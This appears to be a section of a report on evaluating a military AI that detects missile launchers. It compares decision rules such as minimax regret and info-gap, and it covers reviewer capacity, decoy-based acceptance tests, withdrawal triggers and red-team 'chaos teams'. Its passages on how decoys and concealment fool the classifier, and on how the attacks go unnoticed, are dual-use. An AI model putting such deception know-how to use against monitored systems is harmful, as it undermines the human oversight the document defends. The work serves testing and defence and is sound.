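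A buyer who can't defend any probability may compare designs only by their worst case. The mathematician Abraham Wald studied this rule in the 1940s, according to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024). It picks the design whose greatest loss is smallest. Here that is the referring model, with a greatest loss of 65 against 110. The rule ignores how the designs perform outside the worst case.

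A design's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss any available design would have had in the same situation. The referring model's greatest regret is 7, on a day without decoys, while the confident model's is 45, on a day with them. The referring model is therefore also the better choice under the minimax-regret rule.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the worst-case and regret rules, which people sometimes confuse, agree only in special cases. Suppose a supplier offers a third design that sends far more objects to reviewers, and loses 51 without decoys and 63 with them. The worst-case rule now favours this design, because its largest loss of 63 is slightly less than the referring model's 65. But its regret without decoys is 21, so the regret rule still favours the referring model. Compared with the referring model, the third design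 loses 2 less with decoys and 14 more without them, so by expected loss it is the best choice only if decoys are more than 87.5 per cent likely.

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding a third option can reverse its ranking of the other two, even if nobody wants the third, which some theorists consider irrational. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the economist Charles Manski replied that obeying the axiom against such reversals is not a virtue in itself. The dispute doesn't affect the ranking of the two original designs, because as long as losses can't fall below zero, the referring model has less regret than the confident one whatever other options are added.

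### Ben-Haim's info-gap method

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, thinks probabilities are especially unreliable against an adversary. An enemy can invent a deception that nobody has seen, so there is no record from which to estimate how often it will occur. *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence* (Ben-Haim, 2018) proposes asking how wrong an assessment could be before the decision should change.

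Ben-Haim's example is the Tet offensive of 1968. American analysts had seen unusual military preparations in Vietnam, but they believed that the communist forces would not attack during the Tet holiday. If they had changed that one assumption, the same evidence would have pointed to a major offensive, so their assessment was fragile even though it seemed the most likely. Ben-Haim admits that hindsight helps here.

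His info-gap method turns the question into a calculation. The planner decides on the greatest loss he can accept, then picks the option that stays within it over the widest range of error in his estimates. For the launcher example, let L(d) be a design's loss when the enemy uses d decoys, and let L_c be the greatest acceptable loss. The design's robustness is

ĥ = the largest h for which L(d) ≤ L_c for every d from 0 to h

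If each decoy adds the same amount, the confident model loses 30 + 0.8d and the referring model 37 + 0.28d.

| Greatest acceptable loss | Decoys the confident model can tolerate | Decoys the referring model can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6 | None, since it already loses 37 |
| 40 | 12 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 46 |
| 65 | 43 | 100 |

The preferred design changes when the acceptable loss reaches about 41. Ben-Haim's *Uncertainty and Deterrence* describes this kind of reversal as typical of a choice between an option that looks better and one that is less uncertain, and uses it to distinguish his method from the worst-case rule. If as many as 100 decoys are possible, the worst-case rule always chooses referral, but a commander who can't accept a loss above 40 does better with the confident model.

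Info-gap analysis needs no probabilities, but it needs a figure for the acceptable loss and a formula for how losses grow. It also doesn't measure how likely the enemy is to use more decoys than a design can tolerate. With an acceptable loss of 50, the choice between a design that tolerates 25 decoys and one that tolerates 46 matters only if the enemy might use a number in between.

*Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* objects that the method is a worst-case rule in disguise and that it is "local". The method does look for the worst outcome within each range, but the planner's requirement can still lead to a different choice from the one a worst-case rule would make. The second objection is more serious. The method works outwards from an estimate and stops at the first failure, so it ignores any recovery further out. For example, a system might be fooled by 30 decoys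 but recognise 200 as a trick.

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) compares info-gap with expected loss on a similar inspection problem. Customs officers must decide how many of 250 imported animals to test for a rare disease, when letting an infection through would cost 10 million. With an average infection rate of 0.16 per cent and some uncertainty around it, testing ten animals gave the lowest expected loss. Ten was also the info-gap choice if the highest acceptable expected cost was 3 million, and testing ten kept the expected cost within that limit for any infection rate up to 0.148 per cent.

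Troffaes and Gosling were not surprised by the agreement, because they had made similarly pessimistic assumptions in both analyses. Other assumptions gave from two to ten tests under expected loss, and from two to 13 under info-gap. Whichever method the buyer uses, they therefore still have to judge how bad things might get. That judgement is also harder for an army than for a customs officer, because an enemy, unlike a virus, can study how it is being watched and adapt.

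### When referral stops paying

The referring model's advantage depends on reviewers having time for every case. Suppose 30 of the cases it refers are real launchers, reviewers take cases in random order, and nobody strikes an object before it is reviewed. When the reviewers fall behind, launchers go unreported.

| Reviews possible | Loss without decoys | Loss with 100 decoys | Referral has the lower expected loss if decoys are |
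|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 37 | 65 | more than 13% likely |
| 200 | 37 | 99 | more than 39% likely |
| 150 | 70 | 116 | never |

With only 150 reviews, the confident model is better in both situations, so every rule would choose it. Striking objects without reviewing them would be worse, because most of the unreviewed objects are decoys or ordinary vehicles. A buyer should therefore fix the number of reviewers and the time available before comparing designs. Reviewing the objects most likely to be launchers first can work better than reviewing in random order, though good decoys will also rank near the top.

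The figures also assume that the model labels the decoys with low confidence. If the decoys are good enough that it confidently labels 80 of them "launcher", and it confidently dismisses the other 20, none reaches a reviewer. The referring model then loses 117 with decoys, against 110 for the confident model. It also loses more without decoys, so the buyer would be paying for reviewers without reducing losses in either case.

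Raising the penalty for a false strike has the opposite effect. The invented penalty of 1 might suit a missile wasted on an inflatable launcher. If the penalty is above about 3.3, because people may be inside the target, referral has the lower expected loss even when there are no decoys. An attacker has a legal duty to verify a target even when the expected loss is low.

### What an acceptance test should measure

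The buyer can replace most of these invented figures with measurements. The tests should use decoys that the developers have never seen, because a model may have learned to reject particular products. An independent team should set the decoys out, find out which ones failed to fool the system, and improve them before the next round. The system's own reviewers should take part, working at wartime speed. The testers then count how many decoys the model accepts, rejects and refers to the reviewers, and how many real launchers it misses.

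The testers should report these counts separately for each sensor and type of terrain. Suppose a system accepts 20 of 100 decoys as real. That may be tolerable if the errors are spread evenly, but much less so if the system accepts 5 of 80 in open fields and 15 of 20 in factory yards, because the enemy can choose to put decoys in factory yards.

Breaking down the results, for example by terrain, requires a larger test. By the formula that Shrestha and colleagues used for their model vehicles, a system must reject 59 independent decoys in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it accepts fewer than 5 per cent of them. Showing this separately for four types of terrain would take 236 decoys. Copies of one inflatable launcher can't make up these numbers, because they aren't independent.

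The Pentagon now has several documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, and the Department of Defense (2025) published a separate guidebook for autonomous systems in September 2025. According to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how.

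A supplier's statement that it followed this guidance does not replace the results. The Pentagon's developmental-test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools are still emerging, and that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively. Browne and Bailey quote a harsher assessment from a US national security commission, which found older test methods "not sufficient" for AI and said that agencies had no common measures of trustworthiness.

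Browne and Bailey propose five gates that a military AI system should pass before deployment. It should pursue its commanders' goals within the law, have test results that justify confidence in it, remain under organisational control, use suitable data, and have users trained to work with it. They leave decision-makers to set the acceptable error rate for each mission. Thorough testing may take thousands of simulated missions and delay deployment, but they consider this worthwhile because of the harm a failure in combat could cause.

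Their requirements for organisational control would help most after a deception. They include a fallback if the system misbehaves, and a contract that lets the armed forces inspect and update the model. Without that right, a commander who discovers a new decoy may have to wait for the supplier to update the model. Before the system enters service, the buyer should also set a condition for withdrawing it, because people who come to depend on it will find reasons to keep it.

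### Signs of deception in service

A withdrawal condition should include a number that someone can check. Suppose staff use another sensor to examine 20 randomly chosen alarms each day, and the commander suspends the system if six or more are false. At the launcher model's normal precision of 90 per cent, this would happen by chance on about 1 per cent of days. If decoys cut precision to 35 per cent, the check would almost always reveal the problem on the first day, provided that the other sensor can recognise the decoys. A sudden rise in alarms, from 50 to 130 in the example, is easier to monitor, but a real enemy build-up would look the same.

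Concealment is harder to notice. In the original example, the confident model raises no alarm on 950 objects, five of which are launchers. If the enemy hides another 25 launchers, there are 30 among 975. Checking 100 of these objects at random each day would find about three launchers on average, compared with one every other day before. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the defender is at a disadvantage here, since these attacks aim to go unnoticed. They recommend that people watch the algorithms for patterns of failure, which requires staff who do more than clear the queue of alarms.

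Commanders will probably watch several signs at once and need a rule for combining them. Ben-Haim discusses five yes-or-no questions that two other analysts used to judge whether the counterinsurgency strategy in Iraq was working. If the strategy changes only when all five answers call for it, a single wrong answer can keep a failing strategy in place. Requiring only four would tolerate one such error. The same applies to withdrawing a surveillance system, where the enemy may be able to manipulate one of the signs. However, a looser rule would also cause more needless withdrawals.

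### How long a new decoy keeps working

Zhang and colleagues compare the contest over AI with the contest over radar in the Second World War. Both sides kept finding ways to defeat each other's equipment, so an advantage went to whichever side was quicker to notice that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and issue a new one. Zhang and colleagues divide the equivalent cycle for AI into three stages.

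| Stage | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Detect the attack | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts |
| Develop a software fix or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Deploy the change | Hours for software; weeks to train people |

These are estimates rather than wartime measurements, but they suggest where to spend money. If detection takes 30 days, developing a fix takes ten and deploying it takes one, the decoy works for 41 days. Halving the detection time would save 15 days, compared with five for halving the time to develop the fix. Scheduled releases can add to the delay. In a 90-day cycle like the one Maven's developers followed, a fix ready at a random point would wait 45 days on average.

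Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because developers can easily train the model against it. An enemy is unlikely to keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the defender recognises each version within days. Zhang and colleagues add that decoys give the defender training data, since each false alarm is an example of what the model should reject.

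This is more convincing for painted patterns than for good decoys. Someone first has to find out that the target was false. If the decoy and a real launcher look alike in the sensor data, the retrained model will start to reject both. An enemy who knows that the defender retrains on his decoys can also make real launchers look like them. The retrained model should therefore pass the acceptance test again, including its tests on real launchers, before it replaces the old one. Retesting lengthens the cycle, so the commander needs the fallback in the meantime.

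### The fragility trap

Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) argue in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Command and Control* that fast retraining may not be enough. They discuss systems that help commanders decide how to use their forces, where a mistake can do more damage than a wrong label on a vehicle. Armed forces adopt AI for such systems mainly to decide faster than the enemy. Simpson and colleagues warn that this pursuit of speed can lead to a "fragility trap", in which handing more decisions to AI improves routine performance but makes a catastrophic failure more likely.

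They start from the fact that every model leaves things out. A model's confidence applies only to the simplified world it has learned, and an enemy will look for an action outside that world. The events that matter most, such as the outbreak of a major war, are too rare to provide much training data, and simulated wars are built on their makers' assumptions. Rapid updates don't solve this, because developers may retrain the model repeatedly without correcting the same error.

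Simpson and colleagues ask whether a commander should automate the use of deadly force on a prediction with 99 per cent confidence, if the remaining 1 per cent could have irreversible consequences. Even if that confidence is accurate, a system that makes one such decision a day has less than a 3 per cent chance of going a year without an error. They would therefore assign tasks to software according to how serious a failure would be and how quickly a decision is needed. Software might take full control of defence against incoming hypersonic missiles, because doing nothing would be disastrous, but a decision to launch such missiles needs human judgement about the wider situation.

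Simpson and colleagues' other remedy is to make the system "antifragile", Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for things that improve when shocked. An antifragile system recovers from a deception, as a resilient one does, and also becomes able to withstand a worse one. They propose a permanent "chaos team" inside the command organisation to provoke failures with extreme scenarios. Developers would work out why each failure happened and what the system should have done, then retrain it to handle a wider range of similar cases. The team would also disable parts of the computer network on purpose, as some technology companies do to test their own services.

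The proposal sensibly extends an acceptance test, because it continues after the system enters service and doesn't depend on the enemy to reveal a weakness. But Simpson and colleagues report no trial of it. A chaos team may share the blind spots of its own army, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that an army has far more data about itself than about its enemy. Retraining on extreme cases might also make the model worse at ordinary ones, as adversarial training often does. In a fair trial, developers would retrain one copy of a system in the usual way and another with a chaos team, and outsiders would then test both with deceptions that neither group of developers had seen.
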